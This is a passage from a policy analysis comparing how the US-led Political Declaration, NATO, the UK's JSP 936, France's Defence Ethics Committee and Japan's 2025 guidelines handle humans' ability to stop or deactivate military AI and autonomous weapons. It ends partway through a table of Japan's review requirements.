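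Official and press descriptions of the Declaration have tended to overstate its provisions. Steene and Jenks quote one that says high-consequence applications "are capable of being deactivated". Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) mentions a kill switch "so humans can shut it off", if need be. Paragraph J does not require humans to stop the system, and the November text also dropped the phrase about "appropriate levels of human judgment".

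None of this explains who wanted the change. The new wording resembles NATO's, in which disengagement and deactivation were already examples and which included the phrase "when such systems demonstrate unintended behaviour". The bias clause changed in the same way, from the Pentagon's "deliberate steps" to NATO's "proactive steps". The negotiators probably borrowed from NATO's text, which most of the European governments had already accepted, and then loosened it further.

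### Who has endorsed it

Just over 30 states backed the revised Declaration when Vice President Kamala Harris announced it on 1 November 2023. By March 2024 the total was 54, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). More than half were European, and the others included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Libya and the Dominican Republic.

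As of early 2024, many of the states whose military AI matters most had not endorsed the Political Declaration. TheBlaze's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies* lists Brazil, China, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Israel and India among the absentees. It quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, who called the endorsers a "hodgepodge of nations" and said that the countries whose military AI "should worry us the most are not present". Depp adds Pakistan, the Philippines and, more surprisingly, Norway, which had already committed to a firmer stopping provision through NATO.

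### The working groups and the change of administration

On 19 and 20 March 2024 the State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries to discuss how to carry out the Declaration. Fourteen of the countries had not endorsed it and attended as observers. The meeting set up three working groups. Canada and Portugal led the group on accountability, which covered training and documentation. Austria led the group on oversight, which covered legal reviews and senior officials. The United States and Bahrain led the group on assurance, the most technical of the three, which covered defined uses, testing and the safeguards in paragraph J.

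Any shared method for testing a stop mechanism would have come from the assurance group. Madeline Mortelmans, a senior Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that the United States had a "particular comparative advantage" in these areas and that the Declaration was "not just a piece of paper". The full group planned to meet again in 2025.

The process stopped with the change of administration that year, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. It is unclear whether the assurance group had agreed on anything about stopping AI systems by then. In February 2026, Horowitz and Kahn described the Declaration's capacity-building work as "previously done" in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, and suggested that the REAIM summits take over some of it.

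Neither article reports that the United States has withdrawn its endorsement, and the Declaration has no withdrawal procedure. But American policy has moved away from it. Just Security notes that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle, and that its only limit on the use of AI is "any lawful use". A system could meet that standard without complying with paragraph J, which is not legally binding. The other endorsers are still politically committed to the measures, but the United States, which organised the meetings and led the technical work, no longer does either.

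### Was the softer wording worth it?

On the day the Declaration was launched, before its November revision, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) called it a positive signal but an inadequate response to the risks of military AI and autonomous weapons. The November wording strengthens this criticism because a government can now endorse the Declaration, change nothing about a weapon it cannot stop, and say that its existing safeguards are appropriate.

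The main reply is that the stricter first version had attracted no other governments. Depp argues that its chief failing was that the United States was "largely speaking alone", and that the revision fixed this by winning over more than 50 governments. Steene and Jenks call the Declaration "only a first step", to be followed by meetings at which states would help one another put it into practice. That was a fair defence while the meetings continued. Since they stopped, the endorsing states have had to rely on the text, which leaves nearly every decision about stopping military AI systems to them.

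It is also doubtful that the revision needed to weaken the stopping clause so much. Depp links the removal of the nuclear clause to objections from other governments, but there is no public evidence that any government refused to sign because of the stopping clause. NATO's formula, which required states to be able to intervene but let them choose how, was available as a compromise. Most NATO governments had already agreed to it before they endorsed the weaker wording.

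## The United Kingdom: defence AI policy and JSP 936

As a NATO member, the United Kingdom accepts the alliance's principle of governability. However, its own ethical principles for military AI, which the Ministry of Defence published in June 2022, do not mention stopping a system. In November 2024 the ministry turned those principles into instructions for its staff in a directive called JSP 936. One of the directive's 209 paragraphs requires the withdrawal of a system that behaves unacceptably, but none expressly requires that an operator be able to call off an attack in progress.

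### Five principles without a stopping provision

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) covers every military use of AI, from weapons to office software. Its five principles are:

- Human-centricity: staff must assess a system's effects on people, good and bad, throughout its life.
- Responsibility: humans must be clearly responsible for each system, with "clearly defined means by which human control is exercised".
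- Understanding: the relevant people must understand the system and its outputs well enough for their role.
- Bias and harm mitigation: those responsible must work to reduce the risk of unexpected or unintended harm.
- Reliability: systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

Readers have to infer any stopping provision here, and the responsibility principle is the best place to start. The text under that principle refers to duty holders, officials who manage activities that could endanger life. They should not accept a system unless "they can exercise control commensurate with the various risks". For an armed drone over a town, a duty holder would probably need some means of calling it off. But control can take other forms, and a duty holder might accept a small search area and a short battery life.

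The other principles give less support for stopping a system, and none of them requires a means of doing so. Human-centricity gives a reason to withdraw a system whose harms outweigh its benefits, and reliability sets a standard that a failing system would breach. Bias and harm mitigation is closest to the American wording because it concerns unintended harm and calls for "safeguards and performance thresholds".

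The ministry is very unlikely to have overlooked governability, which NATO had adopted in a strategy only eight months earlier. *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) later told Parliament that the ministry had played a leading role in developing that strategy. The 2022 policy does not explain the omission, but it argues against "early self-imposed limitations", which the ministry feared would be arbitrary and soon out of date. It compares AI to electricity, saying that people planning a major system do not begin by debating whether electricity is safe, but deal with the hazards during design and use. The comparison supports the ministry's case less than it seems to, because electrical engineers have long relied on fuses and circuit breakers, which cut off the current when there is a fault.

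### What "context-appropriate human involvement" allows

Under the 2022 policy, weapons that identify, select and attack targets must also have "context-appropriate human involvement". This could mean real-time supervision or "control exercised through the setting of a system's operational parameters".

Either supervision or setting parameters in advance can satisfy the policy, but only supervision gives a person the chance to stop an attack. A crew supervising a loitering munition can watch the video feed and abort the dive. A commander who controls the weapon by setting parameters chooses the search area, time limit and type of target before launch, and it may be impossible for anyone to intervene afterwards.

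The ministry argues that the second arrangement should be allowed because a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles may need defences that open fire faster than a human could react. This is convincing for the ship, but the argument depends on a lack of time, and a munition that circles for hours leaves plenty of time for a human to react. The policy leaves the choice of arrangement to case-by-case judgement and does not limit control by parameters to fast engagements.

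In its 2024 reply to the Lords, the ministry explained the phrase further. The context includes a system's purpose, its surroundings, the threats it faces and the risks of its behaviour, so a battle at sea might justify more autonomy than one in a crowded city. Human involvement means qualified people using their judgement, at any point in a system's life, to "influence, direct or limit" what it does. Under that definition, an engineer who caps a weapon's range years before a war counts as part of the human involvement in its attacks.

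The policy also states that Britain has no "fully autonomous weapon systems" and does not intend to develop them. This commitment covers only weapons without context-appropriate human involvement. A munition that selects its own target within limits set by a commander could therefore be autonomous under the Red Cross definition but not "fully autonomous" under the British one.

The policy also fits poorly with the government's narrow reading of the legal duty to cancel or suspend an attack. A weapon that nobody can reach after launch can satisfy the policy, yet under that reading nobody would have that duty. The commander still has duties before launch, so legal compliance depends mainly on choosing the parameters well.

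### The Lords committee and the government's reply

In January 2023 the House of Lords, the upper chamber of Parliament, set up a committee on AI in weapon systems, which published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December that year. According to UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), a summary of the report, the committee agreed in principle with the government's promise to be ambitious, safe and responsible, but found that "aspiration has not lived up to reality". The committee called for human control at every stage from design to deployment, but admitted that a minimum level would be hard to set.

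The committee came closest to a stopping provision when it recommended that personnel who use autonomous weapons be trained to understand them well enough to have the "confidence and capacity to override decisions where necessary". The government agreed, adding only that operators do not need a software engineer's technical knowledge. In its response, the government discussed training and licensing but did not promise that each weapon would have an override control, which even a well-trained operator would need in order to intervene.

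The committee also asked the government to set thresholds for when a weapon that keeps learning after deployment needs a new legal review. The government replied that a new review would be appropriate if an update materially changed the weapon, but it named no threshold. This test suits a software update that arrives on a particular day better than a system that changes slightly every day, because no single change may ever look material.

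The committee recommended regular independent audits of deployed AI systems. The government promised only to look at ways of bringing in outside expertise.

The committee and the government disagreed most sharply about definitions. The committee wanted the government to adopt a definition of fully autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that, once activated, can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force on their own. The government refused, chiefly because it feared that campaigners and other states would use an official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning such weapons, which it called a threat to British defence interests. It also objected that the proposed definition was based on what a system could do and left out the controls on how people used it.

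That second objection has some force against a ban, but much less against a rule on stopping. Such a rule would have to describe the systems it covers but need not prohibit any of them. The ministry gave such a description nine months later in JSP 936, which says an autonomous system can choose between courses of action "without depending on human oversight and control", though people may still supervise it.

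Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI* reports that critics thought the reply merely confirmed a course the government had already chosen. The government's one practical promise in the reply was to publish a directive on putting the principles into effect, which it expected to do in early 2024.

### What JSP 936 requires

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or JSP 936, is a Joint Service Publication (JSP), an internal rulebook for the ministry and the armed forces. It applies to AI from early research to disposal. It uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended good practice. It does not contain the words "deactivate", "disengage" or "override".

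The stopping provision is paragraph 91, in a section on ethical risk. If a system presents unacceptable ethical risks, its development or deployment "must be halted in a safe manner" until staff can manage those risks. For example, an operational system behaving outside acceptable bounds "must be taken out of use until reviewed at the appropriate level".

Paragraph 91 is stronger than the American principle in two respects. It creates a duty to stop using a system, whereas the Pentagon requires the ability to stop one. Its trigger is also wider, because behaviour can be outside acceptable bounds even if the designers intended it. But the ministry sets those bounds, and the paragraph does not require anyone to build in a means of stopping. It is better suited to withdrawing a whole fleet than to stopping a single attack. If a loitering munition attacked a weather radar by mistake, the ministry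 might have to ground all the others of its type under paragraph 91, but the paragraph would not have required it to give the crew a way to abort the attack.

Other paragraphs bear on control, failure and monitoring. The table shows how binding each is, when it applies and whom it makes accountable.

| Subject | What JSP 936 requires | Force | Stage | Who is accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | State where people exercise control and who is ultimately accountable | Must | Before use, and again if the use changes | The chain of governance identifies the responsible people |
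| Limits | Constrain the system's behaviour, for example by place, time or function | Must | Design and use | Not specified |
| Failures | Analyse likely failures and design against them where possible | Must | Design | The risk owner learns of any that remain |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Demonstrate safe behaviour outside the intended conditions | Must | Testing | Not specified |
| Behaviour on failure | Consider options such as "fail safe" or "fail operational" | Must | Assurance | Not specified |
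| Fallback | Train users for cases that force them back to other ways of working | "Essential" | Training | A nominated person in each organisation |
| Monitoring | Monitor performance and surroundings at an appropriate rate | Must | Use | Not specified |
| Expert checks | Check outputs that support important or risky decisions | Should | Use | A relevant expert |
| Updates | Test both existing and new behaviour | Must | After an update | Not specified |
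| Halting and withdrawal | Halt unacceptable systems and take them out of use | Must | Development, deployment and use | Not specified |

Most of the relevant paragraphs are therefore compulsory, but several leave much undecided. The directive's paragraph on failure requires "careful consideration" of whether a system should fail safe or fail operational, and gives neither option priority. A drone that fails safe might land when its navigation breaks down, while an air-defence system that fails operational would keep working, perhaps less well. The rule on limits, unlike the Pentagon's terminate-or-ask rule, does not specify what a weapon must do when it reaches a limit.

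Accountability rests mainly with a new post, the Responsible AI Senior Officer, which each of the ministry's main budget-holding organisations must fill. This officer must make sure that every AI project has suitable roles with clear responsibilities. The organisation's executive board must also send an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials. These arrangements are more useful to an investigator who needs to know whom to ask after something goes wrong than to a soldier who needs to find out quickly who can halt a system.

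The directive is also less strict than its many "musts" suggest. A cover note describes it as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because supporting tools were still in development, and says that organisations that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply. Staff can "tailor" requirements that a system cannot meet, provided that they assess and manage the added risk. Older systems should comply as far as possible. No paragraph says that the duty to withdraw a system cannot be tailored, though it is difficult to imagine a good reason for removing it.

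JSP 936 supplements existing safety standards and weapons reviews, and its public version replaces references to some internal policies with a placeholder. One of those policies could well require an abort command in a particular class of weapon, but the public cannot check this.

### A surveillance tool that drifts

To see how the rules work together, suppose an army unit uses software that searches drone footage for armoured vehicles and keeps learning from analysts' corrections. It works well in summer, but when snow changes the landscape in winter, it starts to mark tractors as armoured vehicles. JSP 936 expressly covers this kind of software.

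Before deployment, the project team must define the conditions in which the tool has performed acceptably and set performance targets. Once the tool is in use, someone must monitor both it and its surroundings. Monitoring the surroundings may give earlier warning. For example, if nobody tested the tool on snow, the first snowfall is a reason for concern even before errors accumulate. The directive does not specify who must do this monitoring or how often. The Responsible AI Senior Officer must ensure that someone has the job, so a well-run unit might have an analyst compare a sample of detections with the footage each week. The directive also recommends, but does not require, that an expert check the detections if commanders use them for risky decisions.

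Paragraph 91 is less clear about who may suspend the tool. Like the treaty rule on cancelling attacks, it is in the passive voice and names nobody. An analyst can presumably stop relying on the tool, but the commander or the duty holder would probably be the one to withdraw it from the whole unit.

Whether the duty to withdraw the tool has arisen is also open to argument. The general rule in paragraph 91 covers grave cases, in which significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening or the risk is catastrophic. The example that follows is milder and refers only to behaviour outside acceptable bounds. A commander who wanted to keep the tool could argue that a few mislabelled tractors fall far short of severe harm, and that the directive accepts some wrong outputs if the overall result is acceptable. The more natural reading is that behaviour outside acceptable bounds is enough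 to require withdrawal, so much depends on how precisely the team set its targets. If the maximum false-alarm rate was 5% and the rate has reached 12%, the tool should come out of use. If the target was only "good performance", the commander may well be able to justify keeping it.

After the suspension, analysts go back to searching the footage themselves, which is slower and requires practice. Products made with AI must carry a statement that AI was used, so staff have some chance of tracing reports that relied on the false detections. The "appropriate level" for the review presumably depends on the severity of the risk, as approval does under the directive. An organisation can approve minor and moderate risks itself, major ones go to department-wide committees, and the most serious go to the second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers.

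The engineers might then retrain the tool on winter footage. They must test that it now recognises vehicles in snow and still recognises them in summer, because retraining can make a model lose earlier abilities, a failure called catastrophic forgetting. Instead of retraining the tool, the unit could restrict it to places without snow. Either way, the reviewers must be satisfied before the tool returns to use, and the monitoring starts again.

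This procedure is sensible for a tool that gives advice, because people can do the tool's work while it is out of use, and a week's delay in noticing the problem may be tolerable. If the same software chose targets for a munition in flight, the review would begin too late to prevent a mistaken strike.

### Guidance and plans since 2024

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports on the work of the new senior officers. At that time, the ministry still described JSP 936 as its principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly. The second part of the directive, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not publicly available, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from a research project with the ministry's science laboratory. The toolkit may explain who can suspend a system. The Defence AI Centre has also issued an *AI Practitioner's Handbook*, which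 the law firm Burges Salmon says reinforces the message that developers must manage AI risks continuously.

JSP 936 was due for review by November 2026, because the ministry promised to review it at least every two years. It is unclear whether a revised version has replaced it.

The UK Ministry of Defence's priority in 2026 has been speed. In a June letter to all staff, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), its leaders announced a taskforce to bring AI to the front line, including swarms of uncrewed systems, and asked staff to "be bold". They promised a new strategic approach and further work on the ministry's legal and ethical framework for AI. They also planned to explore, with the government's AI Security Institute, ways to rapidly evaluate any model from any supplier. The letter contains no commitment on stopping a system, although swarms make stopping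 more complicated because an operator may need to halt one faulty drone or the whole swarm.

Taking a system out of use also becomes harder as more systems depend on it. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes plans to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the armed forces to find and attack targets faster. If the faulty surveillance tool fed data into such a network, suspending it would affect many units, and its false detections would reach those units sooner. JSP 936 does require staff to consider failures that spread from one system to another.

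Withdrawing a system also depends on knowing what harm it has caused. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian casualties. If the criticism is right, paragraph 91 is weaker in practice, because a targeting system could exceed acceptable bounds and the ministry would lack the records to show it.

A new government under Andy Burnham has continued the push, signing AI partnerships with Ukraine in August 2026 and the United States in September. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson 2026) calls for mandatory testing and more openness about how the ministry puts its policies into practice. It also reports "kill switch" anxieties in Westminster about Britain's reliance on American technology, presumably a fear that the United States could disable systems British forces depend on. Operators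 still need to be able to switch off a system even if its supplier can, and published British policy does not yet settle who should hold either power.

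## France: the Defence Ethics Committee on partially autonomous weapons

The French Defence Ethics Committee, an advisory body, based its position on a definition of fully autonomous weapons, a term the British government refused to define. The committee's *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021) rejects weapons that can rewrite their own rules for attacking targets. It accepts weapons that choose and strike targets within limits set by a commander, provided that humans keep control over their use. The means of control include "emergency deactivation systems if necessary", so the committee treated an off switch as one option among several.

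### A committee appointed by the minister

Florence Parly, then minister of the armed forces, set up the committee on 10 January 2020 and asked it the same day for an opinion on autonomous lethal weapons. She nominated all 18 members. Bernard Pêcheur, from France's highest administrative court, chaired the committee, and General Henri Bentégeat, a former chief of the defence staff, was his deputy. The other members included a historian, a neurologist, the head of a bank and an engineer from the national aerospace research centre. Nearly half of the members were serving officers or ministry officials.

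The committee's opinion of 29 April 2021 sets out six principles and 25 recommendations. The committee informs political and military leaders, so its recommendations are binding only if the ministry turns them into orders. The opinion's scope includes cyber weapons that can kill, for example through an attack on a hospital, but not decision-support software or remotely piloted drones.

### SALA and SALIA

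The committee sorted the more advanced weapons into two categories:

- A SALA (*système d'armes létal autonome*, "lethal autonomous weapon system") can change its own operating rules, particularly on engaging targets, beyond the framework that people have set. It can also compute a decision to act without any commander having assessed the situation.
- A SALIA (*système d'armes létal intégrant de l'autonomie*, "lethal weapon system integrating autonomy") can identify and engage targets too, but only after commanders have assessed the situation and assigned it those tasks, within limits of time and space. It must also have safeguards or built-in features that prevent failures and misuse, and that keep commanders from giving up two duties, assessing the situation and reporting.

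The official English version calls a SALIA a "partially autonomous lethal weapon system", or PALWS.

Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to search ten square kilometres for enemy radars for one hour. If it finds a radar and attacks it without human approval, it can still be a SALIA. If it could change its own mission to search the next valley or attack trucks as well, it would be a SALA. Both would be autonomous weapons under the Red Cross definition. In *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, committee member Jeangène Vilmer (2021) lists existing loitering munitions such as the Israeli Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2 among the weapons that could count as SALIA.

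The line between the categories is less sharp than it looks. The committee accepted that a SALIA might carry machine-learning software that changes its rules during a mission, so the test is whether the change goes beyond the framework. But the commander decides how broad the framework is, and the opinion sets no maximum, so an order to attack any military vehicle in a province for a week would qualify. The committee also conceded that a weapon that overstepped its specifications might, in exceptional cases, give an advantage that commanders would accept. It concluded that the distinction must rest on safeguards as well as proper use.

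### What commanders must be able to do

Recommendation 5 allows only the chain of command to change the targets of a mission in progress or cancel the mission. This is clearer than the British directive, which does not specify who may halt a system. However, the recommendation does not require that the weapon be able to receive an order to cancel.

If read literally, recommendation 5 would also prevent a weapon from cancelling its own attack and a drone crew from aborting a dive without permission. The committee probably intended neither restriction, since elsewhere it suggested that weapons might destroy themselves after losing contact, and it kept the military principle of subsidiarity, which lets people at the appropriate lower level make decisions.

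Commanders should give every SALIA mission a framework that sets its target, its limits in time and space, and its rules of engagement. The weapon must not be able to depart from this framework unless they intervene, and they must explicitly approve any new framework. A SALIA must not give another SALIA a mission outside the original framework without the commanders' approval.

To regain control, soldiers need enough information to follow the mission and predict what the weapon will do next. The committee listed several possible means of intervening:

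- self-destruction if the weapon loses contact with its commanders, adapted to its speed and surroundings;
- constant communication between the weapon and its commanders;
- tracking of the weapon's location;
- a device that interrupts the current manoeuvre or recalls the weapon to base;
- organisational methods, such as confirming an order by two different means.

These are examples, and only some of them can stop a weapon. Tracking, for instance, lets commanders locate a weapon but not recall it.

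Recommendation 17 calls for mechanisms that ensure human control, including emergency deactivation "if necessary". The committee considered a device that disables the system after an incident to be "of major importance", but "merely one solution" among many technical and organisational safeguards. Jeangène Vilmer overstates the recommendation when he writes that mechanisms such as emergency deactivation or self-destruction "should be implemented", because he omits the condition "if necessary".

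The committee had a good reason not to rely on a switch alone. It warned that soldiers who supervise automated weapons may become inattentive, trust the machine blindly or misunderstand what it is doing, so they should not be treated as a last resort able to take over in any situation. This is a reason to keep them better informed throughout a mission, but it does not make a switch unnecessary, because even a well-informed operator needs a way to act.

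### When communications are lost

An appendix to the opinion reproduces definitions from the French armed forces' joint doctrine centre, the CICDE, which are more specific about lost communications than the recommendations are. The centre defines a "semi-autonomous" system as one that cannot change its programming or mission without human intervention. A mobile semi-autonomous system has communication links through which commanders can set, change or halt its mission.

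Commanders may deliberately cut communication links with the system, for example to maintain stealth. If they lose contact unintentionally, the system must keep strictly to the last framework it received. That framework may require it to return, or to complete its mission and then wait for contact to resume. A loitering munition jammed halfway through its search could therefore go on to attack a radar, even if its crew had just learned that the radar was civilian.

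Self-destruction on losing contact would prevent that attack, but an enemy could trigger it by jamming communications. The two approaches are compatible if commanders write self-destruction into the framework before launch. The committee did not choose between them, but it listed the weapon's behaviour after a communications failure among the questions for the legal review of a new weapon.

### Where the English version differs

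The official translation of the Comité d'éthique de la défense's *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021) differs from the French original at several points that affect control.

| Subject | French original | Literal meaning | Official English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency deactivation | "si c'est opportun" | if appropriate | "if necessary" |
| The disabling device | "cet éventuel dispositif" | this possible device | "Such a device" |
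| Means of intervening | "il faut" | it is necessary | "should" |
| Setting a framework | "il est impératif" | it is imperative | "should" |
| Approving a new framework | "Quelle que soit l'urgence" | however urgent the situation | "In any urgent operational situation" |
| Safeguards separating the categories | "techniques ou organisationnelles" | technical or organisational | "technical and organisational" |
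| Why SALIA are acceptable | limited autonomy "ou" command control | or | "and" |

The French version is weaker than the English on deactivation, because a commander who fears that an enemy might trigger a deactivation mechanism could consider it inappropriate even if it is necessary for safety. The French is stronger on the framework, which it makes imperative. It also requires commanders to approve new frameworks however little time they have, whereas the English could be read as requiring approval only in emergencies.

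The last difference in the table may matter most. In the English text, SALIA are acceptable because their autonomy is limited and commanders control their use. In the French, either reason alone seems to be enough, so a weapon with tightly limited autonomy might be acceptable even if nobody could control it after launch. However, the formal definition has the same substance in both languages and requires both limits and safeguards.

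### Does the ability to stop a weapon define a SALIA?

Under the committee's definitions, a lethal weapon system is fully autonomous (a SALA) if it can go beyond its framework and act without a commander's assessment, whether or not it has an off switch. A partially autonomous system (a SALIA), which can be acceptable, must have safeguards, but designers may choose safeguards other than a disabling device.

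The doctrine centre describes a "fully autonomous" system as not subordinate to the chain of command, so nobody can control or deactivate it. The committee found the centre's definitions very similar to the French government's position, but left deactivation out of its own. China goes further than the centre and treats the impossibility of termination as one of its tests for an unacceptable autonomous weapon.

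The committee's choice has some justification. A weapon that could rewrite its own targeting rules would be dangerous even with an off switch, because its crew might not notice the change in time. And a simple missile is not a SALA just because nobody can recall it. However, the committee's reasons for rejecting SALA also count against some weapons it would allow. It argued that SALA would break the chain of command and violate the constitutional principle that France's leaders must be free to direct the armed forces. But those leaders also cannot redirect a munition while it circles for nine hours without a radio link, even if it follows its original orders perfectly.

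### A weapon that cannot be recalled

A weapon without a radio link can probably still be a SALIA. If it searches a small area for a short time, commanders can assess the situation before launch, and these limits on area and time can serve as a safeguard. The committee also noted that, under the doctrine centre's definitions, some weapons that the Red Cross calls autonomous could count as semi-autonomous weapons without communication links.

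The longer such a weapon flies, the harder it is to reconcile with the rest of the opinion. Commanders keep the authority to cancel the mission but cannot use it, and soldiers cannot take over "whenever necessary". They must also report on the mission and evaluate the consequences of every lethal action. If the weapon sends nothing back, they would need another source of information, such as a second drone.

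In its questions for the legal review, the committee asked how reversible the weapon's missions should be, and up to what point commanders should be able to cancel its action. The second question is one of the most useful parts of the opinion, because anyone who answers it has to identify the last moment at which someone can stop the weapon. The Pentagon's directive does not expressly require that. But the committee did not set a maximum time for which a weapon may be out of reach, or say which answers would be unacceptable, so a reviewer could answer "until launch" and still approve the weapon.

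### How ministers responded

The ministry accepted the committee's rejection of SALA more readily than its recommendations on SALIA. According to ActuIA, a French news site on AI, the ministry promised to study the opinion carefully and condemned any wish to develop, use or export fully autonomous weapons. It described these in nearly the committee's words, as weapons that can change their rules for using lethal force beyond their initial framework. In May 2021 Parly declared that France "will always say no to killer robots", but this pledge did not settle the conditions for using SALIA.

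The opinion influenced French diplomacy. In a working paper for the UN talks in Geneva, France (2021) wrote that its guidance on partially autonomous weapons built on the committee's recommendations, and that humans should always make critical decisions about the use of force.

Later policy concentrated on adopting AI faster and covered much more than weapons. In January 2024 the ministry issued an instruction with an AI strategy for all its departments. In May it opened an agency for military AI, AMIAD, to keep the technology under national control. The French Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (January 2025) describes the strategy's aim as accelerating the use of AI in defence.

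None of the nine principles and twelve guidelines in the 2025 opinion mentions deactivation. Guideline 6 comes closest, recommending that AI "where appropriate" let commanders adjust how automated certain functions are. A commander could use such a control to turn off automatic target selection while leaving the rest of the system running. Other guidelines call for training soldiers to recognise when an AI function has failed and needs human intervention, and to fight without AI.

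These guidelines suit decision-support software well. One of the opinion's examples is DeMAIA, which analyses the camera feeds of an armoured vehicle and draws red rectangles around people and equipment up to three kilometres away. If it starts marking the wrong things, the crew can ignore it and watch the screens themselves, provided they have kept up the skill.

It is unclear whether the ministry has since made the 2021 recommendation on deactivation a binding requirement. In *Amendement n° DN549* to the military planning bill for 2024–2030, members of Parliament Chatelain and Bayou proposed that new drones always remain under human supervision. They argued that some loitering munitions could already operate in a fully autonomous mode. They withdrew the amendment.

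### Is the SALIA category too permissive?

Critics object that France has renounced a weapon that nobody wanted and accepted the ones that armies are likely to buy. There is good evidence for the first claim in a July 2020 report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of Parliament, which had already found that a fully autonomous lethal weapon was of no operational interest to the armed forces. The report also defined SALA more broadly than the committee later did, as weapons that choose and engage targets without human intervention in a changing environment. Many SALIA would fit that definition.

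Jeangène Vilmer calls the objection "a legitimate concern". He replies that the committee wanted to make the debate more rigorous and did not intend to legitimise any category of weapon. In his view, autonomy comes in degrees, so it makes more sense to focus on weapons countries might really use and to judge each against criteria; being a SALIA does not make a weapon acceptable.

This is a reasonable defence of having two categories, but it depends heavily on the criteria. They are only advice, and the one on deactivation leaves the decision to whoever judges what is appropriate. The distinction can also blur in use. *Cadre juridique, éthique et normatif*, an undated report from the French business school EGE, describes SALA as weapons that attack without "sufficient" human intervention. This test differs from the committee's, and a government could meet it by declaring its own level of intervention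 sufficient.

The German anti-militarist group Informationsstelle Militarisierung objected instead, in *Frankreich* (2021), that machines would be allowed to do almost everything as long as a human took the final decision, and that the speed and volume of information would prevent that person from deciding competently. The committee shared the worry about speed and recommended better training and information. But the group's description makes the opinion sound stricter than it is, because the definition of a SALIA does not require a human decision before each strike, and commanders can assign the engagement itself to the weapon.

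Jeangène Vilmer later defended the committee's approach more broadly in *Éthique et diplomatie des armes autonomes* (2022). He argues that debates about weapons focus too much on the object and too little on its use, since most war crimes involve the misuse of lawful weapons. This is a fair warning against judging a weapon by its label, but it is less convincing when applied to stopping a weapon, because soldiers can use an abort command only if engineers have built one in.

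## Japan, Australia and other Asia-Pacific states

Japan's Ministry of Defense reviews AI weapons during design, when it is easiest to add an abort command. Under guidelines issued in June 2025, the ministry cancels a project that fails the first review, but none of the review questions mentions stopping a weapon. Australia has described a "system of control" that spreads control of a weapon over nine stages, from law and policy to evaluation after an attack. No stage is specifically about stopping a weapon, though several could contribute to it.

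### Japan's AI policy of 2024

Japan's defence ministry adopted its first AI policy in July 2024. Yamaguchi (2026) traces Japan's work on military AI back to the mid-2010s, but writes that it gained momentum with this policy and the guidelines that followed. The ministry adopted the policy mainly because Japan's population is shrinking and ageing, so its armed forces, the Self-Defense Forces, have to make better use of the people they have.

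Japan's Ministry of Defense summarises its policy on using AI in *防衛省ＡＩ活用推進基本方針* (2024). The policy prioritises seven areas: finding and identifying targets, gathering and analysing information, command and control, logistics, uncrewed systems, cyber security and office work. Under the policy, AI is to support human judgement, and the ministry will ensure human involvement in its use. The Decoder reports that Japan has no plans to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons.

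Like Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement", this phrase could cover either live supervision or limits set before launch. The policy left the details for weapons development to separate guidelines, which Defence Minister Gen Nakatani announced on 6 June 2025.

### How the 2025 guidelines sort projects

The Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025) covers projects from the first concept to the end of research and development. It defines AI as machine-learning software. A munition that compared radar signals with a fixed list would therefore fall outside this definition, even if it chose its own targets.

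Japan's Ministry of Defense first sorts projects by risk. A project is low-risk if the AI's output does not affect any destructive function of the system it belongs to. The ministry (2025) lists carrying supplies, transporting patients and destroying enemy ground robots among the tasks for new equipment. Navigation software for a supply vehicle would presumably be low-risk, while software that aimed a gun would not.

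Stand-alone software that recommends targets is harder to classify. Its output influences attacks, but it may not be part of a system that contains a weapon. On a narrow reading, it would be low-risk, and the office running the project would mostly assess its own work.

Other projects face two kinds of review:

1. A legal and policy review takes place before the project begins. A panel that includes legal experts judges the concept against two requirements, A-1 and A-2. If the project fails, the ministry cancels it. If it passes, the ministry classes it as high-risk.
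2. A technical review then checks the project against seven requirements, B-1 to B-7. It takes place at several milestones, such as before the project starts, before design approval, before testing and before operational use. The ministry's own AI specialists carry it out and consult outside experts when necessary.

Military units take over responsibility once the risks are low enough for them to manage. The guidelines end at about that point, so they contain no equivalent of the British duty to withdraw a system that misbehaves in service. The ministry says that project offices "should comply" with the guidelines, but that it will adapt the process to each project and decide case by case how to treat projects that had already begun.

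The Japan Times points to two weaknesses in the reviews. Ministry officials screen the ministry's own projects, which makes objectivity hard to guarantee, and the reviews depend on how much companies disclose about AI they regard as their intellectual property. Reviewers who cannot see how a system chooses targets will struggle to judge when an operator might need to intervene to stop it.

### What the reviewers check

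| Requirement | What reviewers look for |
|---|---|
| A-1: Legality | The concept allows for distinction, proportionality and precautions |
| A-2: Human involvement | Human judgement and a responsible chain of command have a place in the weapon's use |
| B-1: Human responsibility | Operators can exercise control at the appropriate time and to the appropriate degree |
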